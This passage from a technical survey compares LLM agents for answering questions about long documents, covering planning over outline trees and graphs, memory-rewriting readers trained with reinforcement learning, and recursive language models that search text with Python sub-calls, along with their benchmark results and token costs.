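| Fixed plan | 50.4 | 29.4 | 23.3 |
| Plan that changes during the search | 52.5 | 33.1 | 26.0 |

The fixed plan added between 0.4 and 1.5 points, and letting the model revise it added another 2.2 to 3.8. On MuSiQue, the model correctly answered only 17.6 percent of the questions for which it revised its plan, although these are presumably harder than average.

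Bad plans cause a minority of these agents' mistakes. Sun and colleagues examined 40 of PEARL's wrong answers and traced seven to the plan and 22 to its execution. Jenkins and colleagues attributed 26 percent of their agent's errors to planning. In *PRoH* (2025), a planning agent that moves through a graph, 33 percent of errors came from planning and 43 percent from writing the final answer from the collected evidence.

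Plans get worse as questions require more hops. Jenkins and colleagues' planner wrote the right number of steps for 89.4 percent of two-hop questions but only 66.9 percent of four-hop questions. Having the wrong number of steps made little difference on four-hop questions, where the agent answered 35.1 percent correctly when the number was right and 32.7 percent when it was wrong.

### Plans as graphs, and structure built on demand

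Some plans contain subquestions that can be answered in parallel. To compare Danny's and Alice's tennis careers, for example, an agent can look up both at the same time, then compare them. *Trace Only What You Need* (Zai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes DocTrace, which writes its plan as a graph with an arrow from each subquestion to those that need its answer. DocTrace answers all the subquestions that are ready, then has the model revise the unfinished part of the plan before continuing.

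DocTrace also prepares much less than GraphReader before a question arrives. It builds only an outline tree of the document's chapters, sections and paragraphs. A model identifies the pattern of the headings, and a small conventional program marks the names in each part. No model summarises the whole text or extracts facts from it at this stage.

For each subquestion, DocTrace searches the tree for promising places by meaning, wording and names, then considers the parts around them. If the relevant passages are short enough, the model reads them in their original order. Otherwise, it writes summaries of that region of the document. For a question about how people or things are connected, it extracts the relations from the selected passages and follows them from one to the next. DocTrace stores these summaries and relations, with links to their sources, for later subquestions to use. The store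 starts empty for each new question.

With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, DocTrace scored 41.7 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts graded by word overlap between the answer and the reference. The strongest rival, ComoRAG, which builds several layers of index in advance, scored 34.5. On DetectiveQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about detective novels, DocTrace answered 69.7 percent correctly. Zai and colleagues measured 41.4 percent for ComoRAG on DetectiveQA, but ComoRAG's developers had reported 68.2 percent, so DocTrace's lead is about 28 points by the first figure and 1.5 points by the second.

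Removing DocTrace's outline tree lowered its NarrativeQA score to 37.6 and its DetectiveQA accuracy to 60.8 percent. Removing the store of summaries and relations instead lowered them to 37.0 and 65.0 percent. The tree therefore mattered more than the store for the detective novels, where the order of events is often important. With both removed, DocTrace still scored 34.9 on NarrativeQA, about the same as ComoRAG with its full index.

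That suggests that much of DocTrace's strength lies in the planning and repeated searching that remained, but Zai and colleagues did not test a version without the plan. The nearest comparison in their results is between plain vector search and LogicRAG, which adds a graph of dependent subquestions to a search of ordinary passages. LogicRAG did better on NarrativeQA (30.3 against 26.2) but worse on DetectiveQA (40.0 percent against 50.0 percent), so planning on its own does not reliably help.

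DocTrace also saves plans that worked, removes the names from them, and shows them to the model as examples when a similar question comes up. On one dataset, this made the early answers slightly worse and helped only as the number of stored plans grew.

### Keeping a record of what is missing

An agent can also keep track of what it still lacks instead of listing subquestions. In Xie, Tian and colleagues' *DocNavRAG* (2026), the agent updates a short note after every action, recording what it has found, what is missing, what to do next and whether it can answer yet. For the *Hobbit* question, the note might list Tolkien as found and his university as missing. The missing items serve as a plan, which the agent revises as it learns more.

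DocNavRAG works on collections of documents. Its graph keeps each document's headings and paragraphs and adds links between sections that cite each other, mention the same names or cover similar topics. A model writes summaries only for whole documents and major sections. The agent has four actions:

- Locate searches the whole collection, at the level of documents, sections or paragraphs.
- Navigate moves up or down the headings of a document.
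- Expand follows a link to a related part of the same document or another one.
- Fetch opens the original text.

The agent can use headings and summaries to find its way, but it must base its answer on text it has fetched.

One of the tests asked the agent to judge 88 statements about technical manuals true or false. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the base model, DocNavRAG judged 78.4 percent correctly, and A-RAG, an agent with tools for searching and reading at several levels of detail, judged 70.4 percent correctly. The advantage depends on the base model. Averaged over four tests, DocNavRAG led A-RAG by 6.6 points with DeepSeek-v4-Flash but trailed it by 1.7 with GPT-5.5.

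Xie and colleagues then replaced the note with a fixed sequence of actions, and accuracy on the manuals fell by 3.4 points. Removing the ability to move up and down the headings instead lowered it by 1.1 points. On 21 questions about government documents, the same changes lowered accuracy by 23.8 and 9.5 points. The samples are small, so these drops amount to three statements and one on the manuals, and to five questions and two on the government documents. But in all four tests, including two on scientific papers, deciding the next action from what is missing contributed more than moving through the headings.

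### Choosing how much of the document to look at

Multi-step navigation is unnecessary for some questions and inadequate for others. To answer "What does Table 3 show?", an agent can go straight to the table. To answer "How many figures are in this document?", it has to go through the whole document, and it will get the count wrong if it opens only the most promising sections. *AdaNav* (Xu, López and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts questions before any navigation begins.

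AdaNav answers questions about PDF files using a model that can read page images. It first builds a tree of sections, pages and elements such as tables and figures, with a summary for every page and section. When a question mentions a particular page, table or figure, a simple rule finds it in an index without calling a model. For other questions, the model reads the summaries of all sections. It then either picks a few sections and looks for the right pages in them, or decides that the question concerns the whole document and goes through every page in batches. On MMLongBench-Doc, a set of 1,073 questions about PDFs averaging 47.5 pages, 10.5 percent of the questions went to the index, 76.7 percent to the section route and 12.8 percent to the full scan.

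AdaNav got 65.7 percent of these questions right, against 59.6 percent for SimpleDoc, which finds pages with vector search and summaries. But AdaNav used a newer base model. With the same model as SimpleDoc, it got 59.5 percent.

The sorting itself improved accuracy. When Xu and colleagues sent every question down the section route, with the newer model, accuracy was 4.3 points lower, at 61.4 percent. The gain was largest for questions whose evidence was spread over several pages, where accuracy rose from 43.5 to 54.9 percent. For questions that the document could not answer, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 71.4 percent, because the model was less likely to report that the evidence was missing.

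Better navigation than AdaNav's would raise accuracy only slightly on this test. Given exactly the right pages, the model answered 67.7 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 63.8 percent for AdaNav. Most of the remaining errors come from misreading the right pages.

### Building the graph in advance or on demand

Li and colleagues report that GraphReader used 52,800 tokens per question on texts that averaged 358,300 tokens, or about a seventh of the text. Choosing the starting nodes may account for much of this, since graphs at this length had 14,853 key elements on average. The figure excludes the tokens used to build the graph.

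To build it, the model must read the whole text once, in about 180 chunks. It may write up to 1,024 tokens of facts and key elements per chunk, or at most about 184,000 in total. The summary tree in the earlier worked example took about 88,000 tokens of writing, for a longer text.

Suppose the graph costs $B$ tokens to build and $g$ tokens for each question, while another method costs $d$ tokens for each question and needs no preparation. The graph is cheaper overall once the number of questions $n$ satisfies

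$$n > \frac{B}{d - g}$$

If the other method is rereading the whole text, $d$ is 358,300. With $B$ at about 542,000 and $g$ at 52,800, the graph uses fewer tokens in total from the second question on. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the graph is cheaper from the fifth question on. If $g$ is at least as large as $d$, building the graph never saves tokens.

Jenkins and colleagues measured total token use, including graph building, on 200 MuSiQue questions that each came with a separate text. GraphReader used 14.1 million tokens, or about 70,000 per question, although the texts average only 15,500 tokens. This is the worst case for a graph, because each graph was used for only one question.

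The same researchers also tested their agent with GraphReader's graph and GraphReader's agent with theirs. Their own graph holds short statements linked to names and to the original passages, and their agent finds statements by vector search. With that graph, their agent answered 50.0 percent of the questions correctly and used 9.7 million tokens. With GraphReader's graph, it answered 49.5 percent correctly and used 18.2 million. GraphReader's agent scored five points lower with the other graph than with its own, so an agent designed for one kind of structure may not work as well with another.

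DocTrace, which builds its summaries and relations on demand, used 84.6 million tokens in total on a set of questions about long books, 25 and 30 percent less than two systems that prepare their indexes in advance. It also answered the first question about a text in 58 and 82 percent less time. But it discards its summaries and relations after each question and may have to write similar ones for the next. A prepared graph is more likely to be worth building for an archive that gets hundreds of questions about the same passages.

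Agents can also use more tokens on navigation than on preparation. DocNavRAG read 94.4 million tokens for 172 questions, including those used to build its graph, while A-RAG read 14.7 million. DocNavRAG read 48.4 million tokens for the 21 questions about government documents alone, about twelve times the length of the entire collection.

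## Reading in order with a small rewritten memory

An agent that chooses which parts of a text to open can miss a passage it needs. The simplest way to avoid this is to read the whole text in order, carrying forward only a short memory that the model rewrites after each chunk. This method needs no index or plan, and it lets a model with an 8,000-token window read a text of any length.

With models that were not trained in what to write down, this method was much less accurate than MemWalker but came close to GraphReader's accuracy on texts of 64,000 tokens or more. Later work shows that such training makes a very large difference.

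### The update rule and its cost

Call the question $Q$, the chunks $c_0, c_1, \ldots, c_{T-1}$, and the memory before chunk $t$ $m_t$. The memory starts empty, and the model $\pi$ produces each new memory from three inputs:

$$m_{t+1} = \pi(Q, c_t, m_t), \qquad m_0 = \varnothing$$

After the last chunk, the model receives the question and $m_T$, without any of the text, and writes its answer. Each new memory has a fixed maximum length and completely replaces the old one, so any information the model does not copy into the new memory is lost.

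Suppose the text has a million tokens, the chunks have 5,000 and the memory has 1,000. There are 200 chunks, so the model makes 200 calls and then one more to answer. Leaving out the question and the fixed instructions, the totals are:

| | Per chunk | For 200 chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text read | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens of old memory read | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens of new memory written | 1,000 | 200,000 |

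A text twice as long needs twice as many calls of the same size, so computation grows in proportion to length. With the whole text in one window, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. For a million tokens, that is about 500 billion comparisons, against about 5 billion for 200 separate calls of 7,000 tokens.

Someone who pays by the token may not get that saving. If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the 200 calls cost as much as reading 2.2 million tokens, more than twice the price of putting the text in a large window once. The memory can also be used for only one question. For the 512,000-token text in the earlier worked example, reading in order takes about 615,000 tokens per question, slightly more than it took to build the summary tree. The calls must run one after another, because each needs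 the memory from the one before.

*Chain of Agents* (2024) describes an early version of this design that divides the work between several model instances. Each instance reads one chunk and the previous instance's note, then passes on an updated note. A manager writes the answer from the last note. The method needed no training, beat both retrieval and long-context models by a wide margin, and did better on longer samples. The paper suggests that training would improve the notes, because models learn to write for people and not for other models.

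### Training a model to keep the right things

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained a single model to do all the reading and note-taking, with the memory kept as ordinary text. They started from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, and limited the window to about 8,000 tokens, with up to 5,000 for the chunk, 1,024 each for the question, the memory and the model's output, and the rest for instructions.

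MemAgent uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An attempt is usually one continuous conversation, but in MemAgent it is a series of separate conversations, one per chunk, and the model sees the earlier ones only through the memory. Only the last conversation contains an answer, so only that one can be marked right or wrong.

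Yu and colleagues gave every conversation in an attempt the score of its final answer. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then uses the difference from the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} R_k$$

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Every memory written in the four successful attempts gets +0.75, and every memory in the other twelve gets −0.25. This signal is crude because a careful memory in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the one that dropped the crucial fact. But over thousands of questions, memories that keep useful facts appear more often in the successful attempts.

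The training questions came mostly from HotpotQA. Yu and colleagues mixed the two articles that each question needs with unrelated ones to make texts of about 28,000 tokens. They discarded about half of the questions because the untrained model could answer them without any text. A second stage added harder documents of up to 60,000 tokens. The model therefore rewrote its memory at most about 12 times per text in training. The longest test text had 3.5 million tokens, which takes about 700 rewrites.

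### Results up to 3.5 million tokens

Yu and colleagues asked 128 HotpotQA questions at each length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The Qwen models in the first two rows received the text directly, up to about 120,000 tokens for the first and 990,000 for the second.

| System | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.0 | 44.5 | 2.3 | – |
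| Qwen2.5 14B, million-token version | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Vector search, eight articles, Qwen2.5 14B | 78.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
| MemAgent 7B | 81.3 | 79.7 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| MemAgent 14B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

MemAgent's score fell by less than ten points between the shortest and the longest text, while the scores of models given the text directly collapsed. Those comparison models date from 2024 and early 2025, however, and handle long inputs poorly by current standards.

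The comparison with vector search is more informative. At 896,000 tokens, the larger MemAgent answered two more questions correctly than an untrained model that read eight articles, of about 140 tokens each, found by vector search. At 3.5 million tokens, the lead was eight questions. Accuracy with vector search mostly rose as the number of articles increased from two to eight, and Yu and colleagues did not test more than eight.

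HotpotQA questions are constant tasks, which favour search. Reading in order should have its clearest advantage on information-dense tasks, because it skips nothing. Yu and colleagues came closest to testing this with summarising. Averaged over three measures of word overlap with a reference summary, the larger MemAgent scored 21.8 on government reports, compared with 19.0 for the same model without MemAgent. On meeting transcripts the scores were 31.4 and 29.1. The gains are modest, and the texts were short enough for the model to read whole without MemAgent.

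Without training, the design does poorly on long texts. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, tested it with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The untrained model answered 60.2 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly when the text contained 50 articles, but 14.1 percent when it contained 6,400 (roughly 900,000 tokens). After reinforcement learning, the figures were 70.3 and 58.8 percent.

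### Facts that drop out, and facts that matter too late

A fact from the beginning of a text has to survive every later rewrite. If its chance of surviving each one is $p$ and the rewrites are independent, its chance of surviving $k$ of them is $p^k$. A 99 percent chance sounds safe, but over 200 rewrites it leaves

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$$

or about 13 percent. With 99.9 percent per rewrite, the fact survives 82 percent of the time, and with 99.99 percent, 98 percent of the time.

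MemAgent's results suggest that a trained model is much nearer the upper end. In a text of 3.5 million tokens, two facts at random positions go through about 350 rewrites each, or 700 in total. Accuracy fell from 80.5 to 71.1 percent with the extra length, so the model kept about 88 percent of its correct answers. If dropped facts explained the whole fall, each fact would have about a 99.98 percent chance of surviving each rewrite. Yu and colleagues also put one fact at the very start and the other at the very end, and accuracy at 448,000 tokens was slightly higher than with random placement.

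A rate that high is plausible because the model is mostly copying. Once a fact is in the memory and clearly bears on the question, the next rewrite only has to repeat it. Losses are more likely when the memory is full, and in that case the assumption that rewrites are independent no longer holds.

One failure that Yu and colleagues report shows how this happens. The model had to find the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. Before it identified the company, it filled its memory with the headquarters of pizza chains, tour operators and car-parts makers, in case one of them was the answer. At chunk 289 it read that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai and added the company to the end of the list, but the length limit cut the entry off before the city. At chunk 433 it read that Warrier had worked for Tata. By then it had wrongly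 linked Tata to a line about another company's head office in Faridabad, and it concluded that Tata was based there.

In a different failure, the model had to name the younger brother of a guest star in the cartoon episode "The Hard Easy". At chunk 143 it read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray, but judged the sentence irrelevant because nothing so far had connected Doyle-Murray with the episode. The connection came at chunk 215, when the sentence about his brother was no longer available.

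Shi and colleagues argue that improving how the model updates its memory cannot solve this, because the information that makes the sentence relevant comes later in the text. The model can only store anything that might turn out to matter, as it did with the headquarters, and this filled the memory. Storing less would leave room for clearly important facts but lose those whose importance shows only later.

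### How small a memory can be

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, prove a result about how short a summary can be. They study compaction of an agent's own history, but the proof covers any note of limited length used in place of a longer text.

They connect the problem to an older one in computer science. Alice holds some data, and Bob holds a question about it. Alice may send Bob one message, without knowing his question, and Bob must answer from the message. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length in bits of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Tirmazi and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient summary has exactly this length:

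$$B_{\min}(\varepsilon) = R^{\rightarrow}_{\varepsilon}(\Pi)$$

Here $B_{\min}$ is the smallest summary size that achieves the error, and $R^{\rightarrow}_{\varepsilon}(\Pi)$ is the one-way communication complexity of the matching problem $\Pi$. In the proof, whatever writes the summary plays Alice and whatever answers from it plays Bob, so any way of summarising is also a way of sending a message, and vice versa. The $n$-bit argument described earlier, in which a writer who doesn't know the question must keep all $n$ yes-or-no facts, is a simple case. The theorem extends it to any set of questions and any tolerated error, and lets researchers reuse decades of results on communication complexity.

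One of those results applies, for example, when an agent records the $N$ software packages a project depends on and a user may later ask whether any given package is among them. The summary must be about as long as the list to answer every such question correctly.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The writer summarises once. Tirmazi and colleagues leave repeated summarising as an open problem, but they note that one summary is the most favourable case, since each later one can only lose more.
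- The writer does not know the question, and nobody chooses the question after seeing the summary.
- The theorem counts bits and ignores computation. A lower limit therefore binds every model, however capable, but a size that is sufficient in principle may be out of reach for a real one.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested a real system, Anthropic's compaction service running Claude Opus 4.8, on a list of 15,000 web addresses. They told it that it would later be asked only whether particular addresses were on the list. The service wrote a summary of about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address, that described the general character of the list, including fake PayPal pages and a good deal about hockey in Montreal. Answering from the summary, the model got 50.5 to 55.5 percent of the questions wrong, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item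 is in a set, would have got about a third wrong at the same size. With the full list in its context window, the model got 2 percent wrong.

MemAgent is given the question before it starts reading, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but it does apply at any point partway through the text. The memory at the halfway mark is Alice's message, and Bob has the second half of the text and the question. Suppose the first half of an archive names the younger brothers of 1,000 actors, and the second half reveals which actor appeared in the episode. The memory at the halfway mark must then be able to supply any of the 1,000 brothers. At about ten tokens per pair of names, a 1,024-token memory holds about 100 pairs. More compact notes would hold more, but only up to a limit that training cannot raise.

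The limit holds only if the model reads the text once and keeps nothing but its latest memory. Two systems that build on MemAgent each relax one of these conditions. One keeps all the earlier memories and searches them, and the other reads the text again.

### Searching earlier memories

Shi and colleagues' system, ReMemR1, saves every version of the memory outside the window. After each chunk the model writes a new memory and also a short query. The program compares the query with all the saved memories and returns the one that contains the largest share of the query's words. The model sees this old memory together with the next chunk. In symbols, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the search and $q_t$ the query:

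$$(m_{t+1}, q_{t+1}) = \pi\big(Q, c_t, m_t, \mathcal{E}(\{m_i\}_{i \le t}, q_t)\big)$$

If the model dropped a fact 50 chunks ago and now needs it, it can ask for the fact by name.

ReMemR1 also changes the reward by scoring each rewrite as well as the final answer. A rewrite's score is the change in the share of the correct answer's words that the memory contains. If the answer is "Bill Murray", a rewrite that adds both words scores 1, and a later one that loses them scores −1. Training can therefore identify the rewrite that lost the answer, which MemAgent's cruder signal doesn't allow. The model also gets a bonus when a search brings back words of the answer that are in neither its current memory nor the current chunk, and another for using the required format. The final answer counts for 80 percent of the training signal and the step scores for 20 percent. On the 3-billion-parameter model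 with 6,400 articles, adding the step scores raised accuracy from 63.3 to 66.1 percent.

At 7 billion parameters, ReMemR1 and MemAgent scored almost the same on HotpotQA with 50 articles, at 82.3 and 81.8 percent. With 6,400 articles, ReMemR1 scored 80.8 percent and MemAgent 75.8. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which neither system had trained on, ReMemR1 scored 50.3 percent and MemAgent 44.7 with 6,400 articles. Each score is based on 128 questions, so a five-point gap is six or seven questions, but ReMemR1 scored higher at all eight lengths on both datasets.

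In Shi and colleagues' measurements, ReMemR1 took 15 to 48 percent more time per question than MemAgent. They describe the overhead as negligible because searching the saved memories takes less than 0.2 percent of the running time, but writing the queries takes much longer than searching.

The search can return only what an earlier memory recorded. If the model left out the sentence about Bill Murray as irrelevant, no saved memory contains it. The model can also write bad queries. When ReMemR1 had nothing specific to search for, it sometimes used the example query in its instructions, "who's the president of the United States?" This happened in the failures that Shi and colleagues print and in another group's tests.

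In *MemReread*, Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) built a test in which facts become relevant only later. A text might report several times that a facility called Sector-X registered a "Category-B logical paradox". Much further on, it explains that Sector-X is in City A and that a Category-B logical paradox is a magic anomaly. The question is how many magic anomalies City A had. On this test, MemAgent did better than the plain model it was trained from, and ReMemR1 did worse. Ji and colleagues attribute ReMemR1's result to irrelevant memories that its searches brought back, which disrupted the counting.

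### Reading the text again

Ji and colleagues' own system, MemReread, begins with a normal pass in the style of MemAgent. The model then checks whether its final memory is enough to answer the question. If not, it writes a more specific sub-question and rereads the whole text with that question and an empty memory. The program adds the sub-question and its answer to the main memory and discards the notes from the second pass. The model can repeat this up to three times.

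In the cartoon example, the memory after the first pass would contain the guest star's name but not his brother's. The second pass would start with the question of who Brian Doyle-Murray's younger brother is, so this time the sentence at chunk 143 would be relevant when the model reached it, and the memory would never have to hold all the possible brothers.

Each extra pass over a million tokens takes another 200 calls, so Ji and colleagues designed the reward to discourage needless passes. The model makes four attempts at each training question. Attempts with fewer passes score higher if all four succeed, and attempts with more passes score higher if all four fail. If the results are mixed, the correct attempts share a total of +1 and the wrong ones a total of −1, in proportion to $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the number of rereadings. For example, suppose two attempts succeed, after one and two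 rereadings, and two fail, after none and three. The successes score +0.73 and +0.27, and the failures score −0.95 and −0.05. ReMemR1's step score for the memory provides 5 percent of the training signal.

Ji and colleagues trained all three systems on the same 4-billion-parameter model and tested them on 2WikiMultihopQA at eight lengths, with 128 questions at each. For comparison, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model 400 times as large. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for the small models, the average time per question.

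| System | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 | 1 million | Average of eight lengths | Seconds at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 68.0 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 44 |
| ReMemR1 | 64.1 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 46.3 | 52 |
| MemReread-Flash | 69.5 | 44.5 | 42.2 | 53.1 | 59 |
| MemReread | 70.3 | 54.7 | 45.3 | 58.4 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.7 | 53.1 | 25.8 | 56.8 | – |

MemReread averages 13.8 points more than MemAgent but takes about three and a half times as long to run. ReMemR1 leads MemAgent by 1.7 points, less than the roughly four points that Shi and colleagues measured on the same questions with a larger model.

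Much of MemReread's gain comes from rereading itself, even when the question stays the same. The trained model averaged 47.1 percent when it read the text once, 54.4 percent when it read four copies in a row with the original question throughout, and 58.4 percent when it reread with sub-questions. By the second copy, the model's memory already holds the names that matter, so the model can pick up the missing fact without a sub-question asking for it.

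The reward was meant to avoid extra passes on easy questions. On RULER-QA, where the evidence mostly comes in a convenient order, the model reread the text only 0.17 times per question on average. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it reread 2.8 to 2.9 times out of a possible three.

MemReread-Flash saves time by using lexical search to choose what to reread. The model first reads the whole text. For each sub-question, the program then picks out the eighth of the chunks that best match the sub-question's words, and the model rereads only those, in their original order. This keeps most of the gain over MemAgent and takes about a third longer than MemAgent at a million tokens. Replacing the rereading with plain retrieval lowered the average to 34.5 percent, below MemAgent's score.

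MemReread's advantage depends on the questions. On HotpotQA it averaged 53.0 percent, compared with 52.4 for ReMemR1 and 47.5 for MemAgent. It also trailed InfMem, which fetches chunks of the original text while it reads, by 0.8 to 12.5 points at every length from 128,000 tokens up. InfMem's window grows beyond 40,000 tokens while MemReread's stays under 8,000, so the comparison favours MemReread only when memory is limited.

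Larger models benefit from rereading even without training. With Qwen-Max, which Ji and colleagues estimate has over a trillion parameters, and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, MemAgent's method averaged 67.0 percent, ReMemR1's 69.2 percent and MemReread's 73.9 percent with a single rereading. The same procedure raised an untrained 4-billion-parameter model's score only from 39.3 to 40.0 percent. Rereading helps only if the model identifies what is missing, writes a clear query for it and interprets the passage correctly on the second reading. In 90 percent of the reasoning failures that Ji and colleagues examined, the trained model had misinterpreted a passage.

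## Leaving the text outside the window and searching it with code

Summaries, graphs and rewritten memories all lose details, because a model has to decide what to keep. An agent can avoid this by leaving the text unchanged and writing programs to inspect it for each question. For example, a search for "7 May" finds the line about Caroline's support group even though the summary left out the date. The method needs no index, so it works immediately on a new text. A program can also search or count over ten million tokens without the model reading any of them.

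However, a program only matches characters, so it can find every email that contains the word "refund" but can't tell which customers were angry. Recursive language models, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, deal with this by letting the programs call a language model.

### How a recursive language model works

The harness loads the text into a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a programming session that runs a piece of code, shows what the code printed and keeps its variables for the next piece. Zhang and colleagues use Python. The text is stored in a variable called `context`, and the session includes a function, `llm_query`, that sends a string to a language model and returns the reply. Each use of this function is a sub-call, and the model that writes the code is the root model. The process then runs as follows:

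1. The harness sends the root model the question and a short description of the text, such as its length in characters.
2. The root model replies with code.
3. The REPL runs the code, including any sub-calls in it.
4. The harness adds the code and a shortened version of the printed output to the root model's history, then calls the model again.
5. When the root model marks a variable as its final answer, the harness returns the contents of that variable. The model can also type a short answer directly.

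Limiting the output shown to the model forces it to keep long material in variables. *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026* describes a version built by Prime Intellect (2026), a company that builds and trains such systems. This version shows the root model at most 8,192 characters of output per turn, or roughly 2,000 tokens. A model with GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens could take about 130 turns before the window filled, or somewhat fewer once its own code is included. Each turn can launch any number of sub-calls, so the window does not limit how much text the whole system can read. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a more recent version that allows 20,000 characters.

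Returning the answer from a variable also allows an answer longer than the model could write in one reply. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, models sometimes submitted their plan as the final answer. In Prime Intellect's version, the model writes a draft into the answer variable, can edit it any number of times, and sets a separate flag when it has finished.

### The difference from an ordinary agent

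Many agents can run code, search and call other models. Zhang and colleagues argue that these agents can still fail on long texts because of where the harness keeps the text and the results.

| | Ordinary agent harness | Recursive language model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's text | In the model's window | In a variable |
| Results of code | Added to the window in full | Kept in variables, with a short extract shown |
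| Sub-calls | The model writes out each one | Code makes them, in loops if needed |
| The answer | The model writes it out | Code can build it in a variable |
| When the window fills | Compaction | Rarely happens |

An agent that keeps the text in its window is subject to the window's limit and to context rot. Making sub-calls from code matters most when a task needs many of them. To have 1,000 lines classified one at a time, a model in an ordinary harness would have to write 1,000 separate requests, while in the REPL it can write a loop of three or four lines.

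Some coding agents already store the text in a file and read parts of it with commands, as Belcak and colleagues' simple harness does. That solves the first problem in the table but not necessarily the others.

### A quadratic task with linear reading

The benchmark OOLONG-Pairs shows what the loop makes possible. Its texts are lists of general-knowledge questions, each with a date and the ID number of the user who asked it. Every question belongs to one of six categories, such as location, human being or numeric value, but the text doesn't give the category. A typical task is to list all pairs of users who both asked about a location.

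Suppose there are 1,000 lines of about 40 tokens, each from a different user. After printing a few lines to see the format, the root model could write:

```python
lines = context.strip().split("\n")
users = [line.split(" || ")[1] for line in lines]

labels = []
for i in range(0, 1000, 50):
    batch = "\n".join(lines[i:i+50])
    reply = llm_query("Give the category of each line, one per line:\n" + batch)
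    labels += reply.split("\n")

pairs = []
for i in range(1000):
    for j in range(i + 1, 1000):
        if labels[i] == "location" and labels[j] == "location":
            pairs.append((users[i], users[j]))
```

The first loop makes 20 sub-calls with 50 lines each, which together read the text once and use 40,000 tokens plus the instructions. The second loop checks all 499,500 pairs in ordinary code, which takes a fraction of a second and uses no tokens. A model that read every pair would read about 40 million tokens. If 150 of the lines are about locations, the answer has 11,175 pairs, or over 100,000 tokens at ten tokens per pair, which the model doesn't have to write.

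The code is exact, so all the errors come from the labels, and pairing the lines raises the error rate. Suppose the sub-calls miss 15 of the 150 location lines and wrongly include 15 others. The program still lists 11,175 pairs, but only 9,045 of them (81 percent) are right, even though 90 percent of the lines labeled as locations are correct.

Labels are not enough to find contradictory statements, because a contradiction depends on what both statements say. The model could instead send every pair of batches to a sub-call. With 20 batches, that takes 190 sub-calls of 4,000 tokens, or 760,000 tokens. This is 19 times the length of the text, but far less than reading each pair of statements separately would take.

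Zhang and colleagues show a run in which Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, worked this way. It labelled 787 questions in batches of 100, found 131 matching users and had code list their pairs. The model had its answer by the end of the first step, but the harness did not accept its attempt to submit the variable holding that answer, and the model repeated the labelling five more times. It finally typed out a wrong answer instead of returning the list it had built. The run cost $1.12.

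### The benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues used five benchmarks. The single-needle test is a constant task, OOLONG is linear and OOLONG-Pairs is quadratic.

- In the single-needle test, the model has to find one phrase or number in unrelated text. There are 50 questions. The best models now get nearly all such questions right, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls the set it comes from largely saturated.
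- BrowseComp-Plus is the source of the multi-hop questions with 1,000 documents each. Zhang and colleagues used 150 of them, and the documents always include the ones needed.
- The OOLONG test has 50 questions about lists like the one above. A typical question is whether one category is more common than another.
- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions about shorter lists. Zhang and colleagues ask for the pairs themselves because a model could work out the number of pairs from simple totals. The score combines the share of listed pairs that are right with the share of right pairs that are listed.
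- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues compared the systems in detail on all of these except the single-needle test. CodeAct acts by writing code but has the user's text in its window. One version also had lexical search, and the other could make sub-calls. The compaction agent reads the text in order and summarises whenever its window fills. Zhang and colleagues tested the coding agents OpenCode and Claude Code both with the text in the prompt and with it in a file. The recursive language model used GPT-5 as the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. The table gives the scores in the May 2026 revision of the paper.

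| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with lexical search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.1), text in file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
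| Recursive language model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The scores of 0.0 on BrowseComp-Plus come from systems that try to fit the whole text in the window, which is too small for it. GPT-5's score of 24.0 on CodeQA is about what guessing would give if every question has four options, and many of the CodeQA repositories were also too long for GPT-5's window.

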